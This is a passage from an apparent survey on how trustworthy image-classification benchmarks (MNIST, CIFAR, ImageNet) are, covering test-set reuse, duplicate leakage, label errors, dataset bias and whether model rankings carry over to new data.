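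Roelofs and colleagues also found that, among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest accuracy contests, the public and private scores differed by up to about 1 point. Large gaps were also more common than chance would predict, especially among the best submissions. Some adaptive overfitting probably occurred, but it was minor even in a contest with 35,000 submissions. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, which MNIST and the CIFAR sets only just meet.

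Many people had expected more overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of such contests, says its authors were "deeply surprised" that overfitting had not been a real problem. But a typical contest lasts months, while MNIST has been reused for decades, so the Kaggle results are weaker evidence about MNIST than the recovered digits are.

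### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Nobody knows how often researchers looked at the test results while developing the models in these studies. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, avoided this problem by causing the overfitting themselves. They used the test set to tune hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights).

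They trained eight CIFAR-10 architectures, each with 30 random combinations of settings, and picked the best combination twice, once by accuracy on a separate validation set and once by accuracy on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with new splits of the data. Together with four other tasks, this required training 36,000 models.

Using the test set for selection raised the reported CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, less than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was 0.21 to 0.29 points. The inflation was greater where data were scarce. On RTE, a language task with 2,767 examples in total, it ranged from 1.26 to 2.81 points.

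The order of the eight CIFAR-10 architectures didn't change, but this is weak evidence because most of them were too far apart for tuning to reverse their order. The other four tasks are more informative. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, only two pairs of models changed places, and both pairs were nearly tied to begin with. But when they tuned one model at a time on the test set and its competitors on validation data, 18 of the 40 models across the five tasks overtook at least one competitor.

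Reuse matters for ImageNet because most papers report accuracy on the validation images. Fregonara and colleagues note that PyTorch's official example program tests the model on these images after every pass through the training data and keeps the version with the best score. A researcher who sets aside separate data for such choices is at a small disadvantage compared with one who runs the program unchanged.

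The experiment tested a mild form of reuse, because its combinations of settings were random and didn't depend on earlier results. A person who keeps adjusting a network in response to its test score might overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied a related problem, in which continued tuning improves the validation score but leads to a model that does worse on new data. It found this problem in about 40% of tuning runs.

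### Why comparisons last longer than scores

Researchers mostly use these datasets to compare methods, and a comparison depends much less than a single score on which images happen to be in the test set. A test set with unusually many hard images lowers the scores of both models being compared. The difference between their scores depends only on the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

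Let $n_{12}$ be the number of images that only model 1 gets wrong, and $n_{21}$ the number that only model 2 gets wrong. According to Yadav and Bottou, model 1 is worse with 95% confidence if

$$n_{12} - n_{21} \ge z\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

where $z$ is about 1.7. This is called a paired test.

In their example, model 1 makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and model 2 makes 170. Model 1 misclassifies 40 images that model 2 gets right, and model 2 misclassifies 10 that model 1 gets right. The difference of 30 errors is well above the required 1.7 × √50, or about 12.

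If researchers make many comparisons on the same test set, they need a larger $z$ to keep the chance of even one false conclusion below 5%. In this example, the conclusion that model 2 is better holds until $z$ exceeds 30/√50, or about 4.2, which corresponds to 4,545 comparisons. The separate error rates stop distinguishing the models much sooner. After 50 experiments, the margin around model 1's error rate of 2% is already 0.5 points, wider than the 0.3-point gap between it and model 2's rate of 1.7%.

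Strictly, the figure of 4,545 applies only if researchers choose all the comparisons in advance, which they don't. It still helps explain why the models' ranking changed so little on the recovered digits even though every error rate rose.

Another reason is that the models tend to get the same images right and wrong. If two models do so on nearly every image, and the test score of one is accurate, the score of the other can't be far off. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

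Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images while keeping every score within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The usual calculation gives about 257,000 models, and accounting for similarity between models roughly quadruples that number. On CIFAR-10, where models from an automated architecture search agreed on more than 97% of images, the number grew about tenfold. These figures assume that researchers choose the models in advance. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can also help when researchers choose models based on earlier test results, but only if the models they might try are similar enough to each other.

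Researchers' habits may also help keep test sets reliable. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt have shown that a test set stays reliable for longer if people pay attention only to results that beat the previous best, because the other results then don't influence what they try next. Recht and colleagues point out that researchers may already do roughly this, but they found little evidence either way in their data.

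Arora and Zhang instead consider how little information it takes to describe a model. They imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created and knows everything discovered before then but nothing since. If this expert could reproduce a network from a 426-bit description, the network is one of at most about $2^{426}$ that such descriptions could specify. The logarithm of that number is small enough that a version of the formula for models fixed in advance still gives a useful answer.

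ResNet-152, a large residual network, had a top-5 error of 4.49% on ImageNet's validation images. Arora and Zhang calculate that its true error is at most 7.39%, with 95% confidence. This figure, their most favourable, assumes that AlexNet's design owed nothing to the 2012 images, so that the expert could already know about it, and that English text takes one bit per character. Less favourable assumptions raise the limit to 9.49%. Both limits are far from the worst case, in which the test score would mean almost nothing.

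### Copies of test images in the training data

A test score can also be too high because the model trained on some of the test images. Unlike adaptive overfitting, this problem, called leakage, can affect a test set the first time anyone uses it. MNIST has almost no leakage from duplicate images. Yadav and Bottou found only three duplicate digits in the entire NIST collection, and MNIST's creators had removed the only one that would have affected their dataset.

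The CIFAR sets have many more duplicates. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a neural network to find the training image most similar to each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by hand. They counted exact copies, versions of the same photograph with different colours or cropping, and different photographs that were almost indistinguishable. They found such duplicates in the training set for 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100. Including duplicates within the test sets, the totals are 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's.

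Networks make far fewer errors on these duplicated images than on the full test set. ResNet-110 misclassified none of the duplicates in CIFAR-10, compared with 5.3% of all test images. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 2.9% of the duplicates and 26.1% of all test images.

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from 80 Million Tiny Images to make the ciFAIR datasets. Across six networks, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two networks that had been 0.01 points apart swapped places.

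The duplicates account for only part of this rise. Leaving them out would increase ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.26% to about 5.4%, but its error on ciFAIR was 5.77%. The replacement images must therefore have been harder than the typical CIFAR-10 image, as were the new images collected by Recht and colleagues. On CIFAR-100 the duplicates account for most of the rise, since leaving them out would increase the error from 26.05% to about 28.3%, compared with 29.24% on ciFAIR.

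Barz and Denzler worry that duplicates favour large networks, which can memorise more of the training set, and that this may have kept researchers from publishing smaller networks that generalise just as well. Their experiment can't test this, because all six networks were large enough to memorise the entire training set.

Leakage becomes harder to control when researchers add training data from elsewhere. Anyone who adds 80 Million Tiny Images, for example, risks training on the CIFAR test images. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes removing about 24,000 copies of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 copies of CIFAR-100 test images from the collection before training. The count depends heavily on how a copy is defined. Another research group used a looser definition and found nearly 14 million duplicates of the 10,000 test images in the collection.

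Large collections of web images can contain test images too, but this doesn't always affect the scores much. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) looked for copies of test images from several benchmarks in JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, and removed fewer than 50,000 images from it before training the main model. The paper also tried leaving the copies in the training data and removing the affected images from the test sets instead, which barely changed the accuracy.

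That is reassuring about the high CIFAR scores of networks trained on collections like JFT-300M, but less so about more recent models trained on billions of images and captions from the web. ImageNet's photographs also came from the web, so such a model may have trained on some of the test photographs along with text naming what they show. Its developers can rule this out only by searching the training data for copies, which outsiders usually can't do if the data are private.

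## What the labels and categories measure

A test score can mislead even if no model has trained on the test images, because it only measures agreement with labels that people attached to the pictures. ImageNet's makers found very few wrong labels, but they checked only whether each picture contained the object its label named. Researchers who later applied stricter checks found far more problems.

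Some labels are wrong. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes an ImageNet photograph labelled "bee" that shows a bee-fly, which is a type of fly. A model that correctly answers "fly" is marked wrong. Other pictures are ambiguous. The paper's title comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel, which ImageNet labels "dough" and a model classified as "bagel".

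Sometimes the problem is the categories themselves. ImageNet has a class for "sunglasses" and another for "sunglass", which WordNet defines as a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that both classes contain pictures of sunglasses, so a model has no sensible way to distinguish them.

### Label errors in the four datasets

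Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in all four datasets. Checking every image by hand would have cost too much, so they used a neural network to flag images where it gave the recorded label a low probability and another class a high one. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged image and chose the recorded label, the network's label, both or neither. The recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it alone.

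| Dataset | Suspicious images | Label errors | Errors where most workers preferred the network's label | Errors as share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 10 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 18 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 318 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet-1k (validation) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 1,428 | 5.83% |

The best CIFAR-10 result leaves only about 30 errors, fewer than the 54 labels in the table, so the model must have given the recorded answer on at least 24 of those 54 images. Those answers aren't necessarily wrong, because the workers reached no majority on 32 of the 54. But a slightly higher score near the top of CIFAR-10 could come from matching doubtful labels.

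The ImageNet figure is probably too low, because the network can't flag every bad label. Experts spent about 67 seconds on each of 1,000 unflagged images, compared with an average of 5 seconds for the Mechanical Turk workers, and found problems with 16%. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that nearly 20% of ImageNet's validation labels are faulty. More than half of the problem images in the unflagged sample, though, fitted both the recorded label and another one, so the recorded label wasn't false.

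In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with seven trained annotators. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those for the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The annotators marked only objects that stood out at first sight, so some labels counted as incorrect may name something small in the background.

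### Images that fit several labels

Many of these problems arose because ImageNet's workers checked pictures against one class at a time. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers never chose between classes and didn't know what the other classes were. Each picture's label came from the search query that had found it.

Tsipras and colleagues tested how much this mattered on 10,000 validation images. They collected about 14 possible labels per image from ten models and the original dataset, then asked workers about each label separately, as ImageNet's makers had done. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's own label. When other workers saw the most plausible labels side by side and had to pick one per object, they chose far fewer labels.

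In 2,156 of the 10,000 images, the workers found objects from more than one class. For 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was not the labeled one. For example, ImageNet may label a picture "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, when the wearer's military uniform is more prominent.

Estimates of how many ImageNet images have more than one valid label vary a lot. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had experts review models' answers and found that about 20% of images did. But *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that their figure for a random sample of 1,000 images was 30%. Volkov and colleagues found 33.3%. They had first asked annotators to mark every object, but stopped because the results depended on how hard each person looked.

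A model that recognised everything in such a picture would still have to guess which object the label names. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, calculated how well it could do by guessing at random among the correct labels:

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|L_i|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in a class and $|L_i|$ is the number of labels that fit image $i$. For "desktop computer" the result is about 30%, because most pictures in the class also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which have their own classes. Yet Noisy Student, one of the best networks of the time, got 71.1% of the pictures right. It had apparently learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use, which raises its score without making it better at recognising objects.

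### Which of the remaining mistakes are real

To find out what the best models still got wrong, Vasudevan and colleagues scored a model with a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% on 20,000 validation images, accepting any label that Shankar and colleagues had approved. Five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes. In one case they confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by identifying a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis look like in that city.

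Only 378 of the 676 were real mistakes. In the other 298 cases, the model was right, the answer was unclear or the original label was faulty. The reviewers classed about 40% of the real mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. For instance, the model labeled one picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Most of the others were subtler, such as confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog.

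This kind of review can only raise a model's score, because it covers only answers that had counted as wrong. It misses answers that had counted as right because the model and the label shared a mistake, so the corrected accuracy of 97.9% is probably somewhat too high.

### Categories that don't fit, and the dog breeds

Correcting individual labels doesn't help much if the category is unclear. Kisel and colleagues found that all the validation images for "canoe" show kayaks, although the training images are mostly of canoes. This matters especially for models that classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. One such model, OpenCLIP, got 48% of the "canoe" images right, and 100% after Kisel and colleagues renamed the class "kayak".

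ImageNet's animal classes are particularly problematic. A biologist working with Kisel and colleagues found that only one validation image in the "black-footed ferret" class showed that species, while 80% showed domestic ferrets. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports a review, carried out with ecologists, of ImageNet-1k's 269 wild-animal classes. Of these classes, 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with others. No wildlife experts had helped to make the dataset.

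The 90 dog breeds that the organisers added in 2012 make up 9% of the score, because every class has the same number of test images. If a method got 10 points better at telling these breeds apart and no better at anything else, its top-1 accuracy would rise by 0.9 points. That is close to the 1.2 points by which the architecture found on CIFAR-10 beat the best human design.

Telling dog breeds apart is a real skill that makes the test harder, but few people have it. Whether models have overtaken people on ImageNet therefore depends partly on how many of its categories are animals. On 1,000 images, the best person tested by Shankar and colleagues scored 97.4% against Vasudevan and colleagues' corrected labels, while the better of their two models scored 98.6%. The model led only on living things, by 98.4% to 95.4%. On objects the person was slightly ahead, by 99.0% to 98.8%.

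### The top-5 measure

Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate how the contest's five-guess rule can go wrong. In their example, a photograph of a dog on a street is labelled "miniature schnauzer".

| Model | Its five guesses | Top-5 result |
|---|---|---|
| A | miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan | correct |
| B | standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier | wrong |

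The formula for top-5 error gives Model A's guesses the values 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and takes the smallest, so its four absurd guesses don't raise its error above 0. Model B's guesses all get 1, so its error is 1, even though it recognised a schnauzer and may have named other things that are really in the street.

Lists as odd as Model A's are probably rare. Beyer and colleagues found that models' second and third guesses were less accurate than their first but far better than chance, and that models with more accurate first guesses also had more accurate later ones. A more common problem is that top-5 accuracy is too generous when a picture shows only one object, since a model gets four extra tries at naming it. Tsipras and colleagues suggest accepting any label that fits the picture but allowing only one guess. Scoring models this way removed nearly all the difference in accuracy between pictures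 with one object and pictures with several.

### What the photographs leave out and include

ImageNet's pictures came from web searches, and the web doesn't cover the world evenly. Shreya Shankar and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 45% of ImageNet's photographs came from the United States, and only about 3% from China and India combined. Models trained on ImageNet were worse at recognising bridegrooms in photographs from Ethiopia and Pakistan than in those from the United States and Australia. The test images have the same skew as the training images, so an ImageNet score doesn't reveal this weakness.

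Relabelling doesn't fix the skew and can introduce another. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that all their annotators had European backgrounds and had to read up on unfamiliar classes such as "abaya", a robe worn by many Muslim women.

The full ImageNet database also had 2,832 categories for people, which came from WordNet like the rest of its categories. Some were slurs, and others, such as "philanthropist", described things that a photograph can't show. In 2019 Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen drew public attention to them with ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied these labels to visitors' own photographs. ImageNet's makers then judged 1,593 of the categories offensive or otherwise unsafe and removed them. They considered only 158 of the remaining 1,239 easy to recognise in a picture.

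This had almost no effect on published scores, because ImageNet-1k has only three classes for people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player. In 2021 ImageNet's makers also blurred the faces in ImageNet-1k to protect privacy, which lowered models' accuracy by at most about 1 point. The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images didn't change CIFAR scores, but it removed the source researchers had used for new CIFAR test images.

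The main objection to the slurs and to the use of people's photographs without consent is that they harm the people shown, whether or not they affect accuracy, so a more accurate test set wouldn't answer it. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a thesis that criticises how ImageNet's makers sourced the images and how they labelled people, calls such datasets "a pyrrhic victory for computer vision".

### When label errors change a ranking

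The usual defence of imperfect labels is that they hurt every model about equally. For random errors this is true. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the test labels is wrong, and each wrong label is a random pick from the other $K-1$ classes. A model whose true accuracy is $a$ will then have an expected score of

$$(1-\rho)\,a + \rho\,\frac{1-a}{K-1}$$

The first term covers images with correct labels, and the second covers images where a wrong answer happens to match a wrong label. If 6% of the labels are wrong and there are 1,000 classes, a 2-point gap between two models shrinks to about 1.9 points. The better model should still score higher, apart from sampling error.

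But many of ImageNet's label errors aren't random. The training labels came from much the same process as the test labels, so a network can learn to repeat the mistakes. Suppose again that 6% of the labels are wrong. Model A gets 90% of the correctly labelled images right and repeats half of the wrong labels, for a score of 0.94 × 90% + 0.06 × 50%, or 87.6%. Model B is better at recognising images, getting 91% of the correctly labelled ones right, but it repeats none of the wrong labels and so scores only 85.5%.

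Correcting the labels has usually changed rankings very little. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found almost the same order after the corrections. Beyer and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set by having workers judge labels suggested by six models, and accepted any label that fitted. Among the 29 single models whose scores they list, only two pairs changed places, and the models in each pair had been at most half a point apart.

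The gaps between the best models were smaller on the new labels. In the weaker half of Beyer and colleagues' models, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 in the stronger half. For example, Noisy Student led BiT-L, another Google network, by 0.83 points on the old labels but only 0.01 on the new ones.

Northcutt and colleagues found that model rankings on ImageNet reversed when they looked only at images whose labels they had corrected. ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last place to first, while the much larger NASNet fell from first to 29th. These images made up only 2.9% of the test set after unclear cases were removed. Their share would have to reach about 9% for ResNet-18 to overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test set. On CIFAR-10, a rise of 5 percentage points in that share would be enough for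 the small VGG-11 to overtake VGG-19.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning the patterns in the wrong labels. The way they chose the images may also have contributed, because an ImageNet picture entered this group only if a ResNet-50 had predicted a different label and workers had chosen that label over the original. This probably favours similar networks such as ResNet-18.

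Corrections also matter when some of the models have learned from ImageNet's labels and others haven't. Volkov and colleagues' results include these four models:

| Model | Type | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.33% | 91.38% |
| EfficientNetV2 | trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.07% | 88.23% |
| SigLIP2-g | trained on images with captions | 86.74% | 88.99% |
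| GPT-5.4 | general-purpose model for text and images | 72.54% | 77.64% |

After the relabelling, SigLIP2-g overtakes EfficientNetV2, and GPT-5.4 gains about 5 points while EVA-02 gains almost nothing. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, reports a larger reversal after relabelling 625 classes. A SigLIP model goes from 1.8 points behind to 0.8 points ahead of a version of DINOv3 that uses ImageNet's training labels.

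Some of SigLIP's gain could come from the relabelling. The annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, which, like SigLIP, learned from captioned images, and Volkov and colleagues admit that these suggestions may have influenced the annotators' choices. That could decide the order of two models with close scores, like SigLIP2-g and EfficientNetV2, but it is much less likely to explain EVA-02's lead of nearly 14 points over GPT-5.4 on the new labels.

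## Whether gains carry over to other everyday photographs

Suppose a new network scores 80% on ImageNet and an older one scores 75%. People draw three different conclusions from results like this and often confuse them. The first is that the new network will also get about 80% of other photographs right. The second is that it will still beat the older network on those photographs, even if both scores change. The third is that the new network's design would also beat the older design if someone trained both from scratch on different pictures. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

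Researchers can check whether models' scores and ranking carry over by running the finished models on new photographs, as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNetV2. Checking whether the method carries over requires new training. Kornblith, Shlens and Le did this on 12 existing datasets in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), and Salaudeen and Hardt did it in *ImageNot* (2024) on a dataset they built to be very unlike ImageNet.

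### How recognisable each dataset is

Image datasets differ from one another more than their makers intended. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which dataset a picture came from, using 1,000 training images from each of 12 datasets, including ImageNet, Caltech-101 and 80 Million Tiny Images. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

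The classifier's success is partly unsurprising, because some datasets consist of street scenes and others of single objects. But when shown only cropped pictures of cars, it still identified which of five datasets they came from with 61% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

Torralba and Efros call such peculiarities dataset bias and describe several causes. Search engines return particular kinds of pictures. Photographers take pictures of an object in similar ways, so an image search for "mug" mostly finds mugs with the handle on the right. Labellers use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". A dataset may also have too few pictures without the object. If it has no pictures of lakes without boats, a program can learn to find boats by looking for water.

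They also tested whether the bias affects object recognition. They trained each program on one dataset to find pictures containing cars, and scored it by average precision, which is high when a program ranks the pictures with cars above the rest. The programs averaged 53.4% on the dataset they had learned from and 27.5% on the others. The score fell from 96.9% to 26.7% for the program trained on Caltech-101, and from 57.4% to 34.4% for the one trained on ImageNet.

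A score can also change because the new pictures are easier or harder. At finding people, the program trained on ImageNet did better on the other datasets (33.9% on average) than on ImageNet itself (20.7%), because two of those datasets were very easy. Yet it still scored only 76.7% on Caltech-101's people, compared with 99.6% for a program trained on Caltech-101.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing game with modern networks and much larger collections of web images. Their network had to identify which of three collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) each image came from, and it was right for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. When ImageNet replaced DataComp, the network's accuracy rose to 92.7%.

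The network might have relied on traces of how each collection had compressed its files. To test this, Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise or shrank them. Accuracy was still 68.4% at 32 × 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR image. They also divided one collection at random into three parts, and no network could tell which part a new image came from. The collections therefore differ in what the pictures show, but Liu and He couldn't say exactly how. The human participants had noticed some differences, such as white backgrounds in DataComp. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) then tried to identify the forms the bias takes. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), people now use the guessing game widely to measure dataset bias, even on number plates and text.

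The game doesn't measure whether dataset bias hurts models. White backgrounds help a network recognise DataComp images, but they needn't make mugs harder to recognise. To find that out, researchers have to test models on the task itself.

### What happens to the scores

Accuracy fell even on ImageNetV2, whose makers had tried to copy ImageNet's original procedure. Other new test sets deliberately differ from ImageNet. ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, shares 113 classes with ImageNet but shows objects rotated, from unusual viewpoints, and against varied backgrounds. According to Salaudeen and Hardt, the top-1 accuracy of standard ImageNet models drops by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet. Some of its labels are questionable, but a large drop remains after accounting for them.

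A drop on ObjectNet is easy to understand, because a photograph of a chair lying on its side is unusual. A drop on LAIONet is more puzzling. Shirali and Hardt (2023) built LAIONet in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* to find out what ImageNet would look like if its makers had chosen images by their captions alone. They selected images from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. An image qualified if its caption contained a name for an ImageNet class and was close in meaning to WordNet's definition of that class. The second condition is necessary for words like "puma", which is another name for the class "cougar" but usually means a brand on the web.

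Shirali and Hardt removed unsuitable pictures, such as those that fitted several classes, leaving 822,000 images in 915 classes. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on these images than on ImageNet. Giving common classes more weight, to reflect their frequency on the web, lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

LAIONet's pictures don't seem harder in themselves. The accuracy of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, differed by only 2% between the two datasets. This comparison may favour LAIONet, though, because LAION's makers had used CLIP to filter their images, and Shirali and Hardt used it to compare captions with definitions.

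They think that variety explains the drop. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's, and models tended to do worst in the classes where this difference was largest. ImageNet's workers had looked at each picture before accepting it, so they could favour typical examples. A caption gives much less away. Let $X$ be the picture, $T$ its caption, and $S = 1$ mean that it was selected. If the selection uses only the caption, then

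$$p(X \mid T, S=1) = p(X \mid T)$$

The equation means that once we know a picture's caption, we learn nothing more about the picture from knowing that it was selected. The equation fails if someone looked at the picture before selecting it.

Shirali and Hardt found support for this in the three versions of ImageNetV2, which differ in how many workers had to agree on a picture. The version requiring the least agreement was about as varied as LAIONet, and the one requiring the most was closest to ImageNet. Other researchers had recovered the original captions for a third of ImageNet's training images, and Shirali and Hardt also used these to find the LAION pictures with the most similar captions. Those pictures were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of classes. The recovered captions may be incomplete, so the ImageNetV2 comparison is the better evidence.

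An ImageNet score mostly measures how well a model recognises typical pictures of things. The score can be fairly accurate for those pictures and still be higher than the model's accuracy on the pictures people actually put on the web.

### What happens to the order

The ranking of models is much more stable. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). When they plotted accuracy on a new test set against accuracy on ImageNet, the models fell close to a straight line.

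The line is straight only if the axes are stretched near 0% and 100%. A gain of one point means more for a model at 98% than for one at 50%, so Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy $p$ to

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction is the number of right answers for every wrong one. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy raises it from 1 to 1.5, and going from 90% to 93.1% raises it from 9 to 13.5. Both gains multiply it by 1.5, so they count as equal steps.

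They fitted the line to 78 models with no special protection against distribution shift. It accounted for nearly all the variation between models on ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ = 1.00), 95% on ObjectNet, and 83% on a small set of YouTube video frames whose categories matched ImageNet's poorly.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations on variants of CIFAR-10 as well. These held across different architectures, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. They were weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for a set of tissue images.

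A good fit means a model that is clearly better on ImageNet will almost always be better on the new photographs too. It is weaker evidence about two models half a point apart, because the models tested range from AlexNet to networks more than 20 points more accurate. Over such a range, a line can fit very well even if many models with similar accuracy swap ranks on the new photographs.

The line also gives a fairer way to judge methods meant to help models cope with new data. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but the first lost much less. Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as

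$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the old test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is the new accuracy that the line predicts from the old. If the line predicted 70% for the first model, its effective robustness would be 5 points.

Of the 204 models, 86 used some technique intended to make them more robust, and most of these were still close to the line. The techniques often helped with artificial noise or blur, but not with new photographs. Some models trained to resist deliberate tampering were above the line on video frames, by 6.7 points on average in one test. But the training also made them less accurate overall, and the ResNet-50 versions did 8.5 points worse on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

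### Models that leave the line

Among accurate models, the main exceptions in Taori and colleagues' tests were trained on much more data. One trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and some trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. These gains were small compared with the accuracy models lose on new photographs. Extra data didn't always help, since one network trained on Google's 300 million JFT images was slightly below the line.

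The linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on another test set can also fail because of how the test images were chosen. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet do little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy. The plot therefore bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy, and how much ImageNet gains appear to carry over to these pictures depends on whether a researcher compares models below or above that point.

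Models trained on images with captions are a more important exception. CLIP was about as accurate on LAIONet as on ImageNet, so it could be a few points behind an ImageNet-trained model on ImageNet and still beat it on LAIONet. Shirali and Hardt report that in 2022 Fang and colleagues traced this robustness to the variety of the training images as the likely main cause, after ruling out the size of the training set, the use of language and the training objective.

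ImageNet accuracy is also a limited guide for choosing between these image-text models. *LOVM* (2023) studies how to predict, from a written description of a task, which model will do best on it. *LOVM* found that the true ranking of the models changed clearly from one dataset to another. Ranking them by ImageNet accuracy missed these changes because it gives the same order for every dataset.

Model rankings therefore carry over best when the models were trained on the same data. Most ImageNet models shared training data when researchers discovered that rankings carry over, but this is much less true now that people compare models trained on different private collections.

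### Training the same designs on other datasets

Kornblith and colleagues took 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% and tried them on 12 other datasets. These included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101, and sets of food, flowers, pets, cars and aircraft. The researchers used each network in three ways:

- They kept a network trained on ImageNet as it was and trained only a simple classifier on its last internal layer. This tests its features, the measurements it has learned to take from a picture.
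- They fine-tuned the trained network, which means that they continued training all its layers on the new dataset.
- They discarded what it had learned and trained the same design from scratch.

The table shows how closely ImageNet accuracy matched average accuracy on the 12 datasets. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The rank correlation is based only on the order of the models.

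| Use of the network | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Trained from scratch | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Fixed features, publicly available versions | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Freiesleben and Zezulka cite this study as evidence that rankings carry over almost perfectly, and contrast it with the poor results that Torralba and Efros found. That is true of the top two rows, but those networks had already learned from ImageNet. The third row covers the design alone, where the relation is much weaker. The contrast is also doubtful, because Torralba and Efros didn't train their programs on the new dataset.

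For models trained from scratch, the correlation depends heavily on dataset size. It was 0.29 and not statistically significant on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training examples, but 0.86 on the five larger ones, which include both CIFAR sets. This supports Hardt's view that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rank models similarly, and suggests that ImageNet poorly predicts which design will learn best from a few thousand pictures.

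The result in the last row of the table was unexpected. Kornblith and colleagues first used publicly available versions of the networks and found almost no relation between ImageNet accuracy and the quality of the features. They traced this to four training details that several of the networks shared: dropout, label smoothing (which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the right answer), an extra output partway through the network, and the omission of an adjustable scale in batch normalization.

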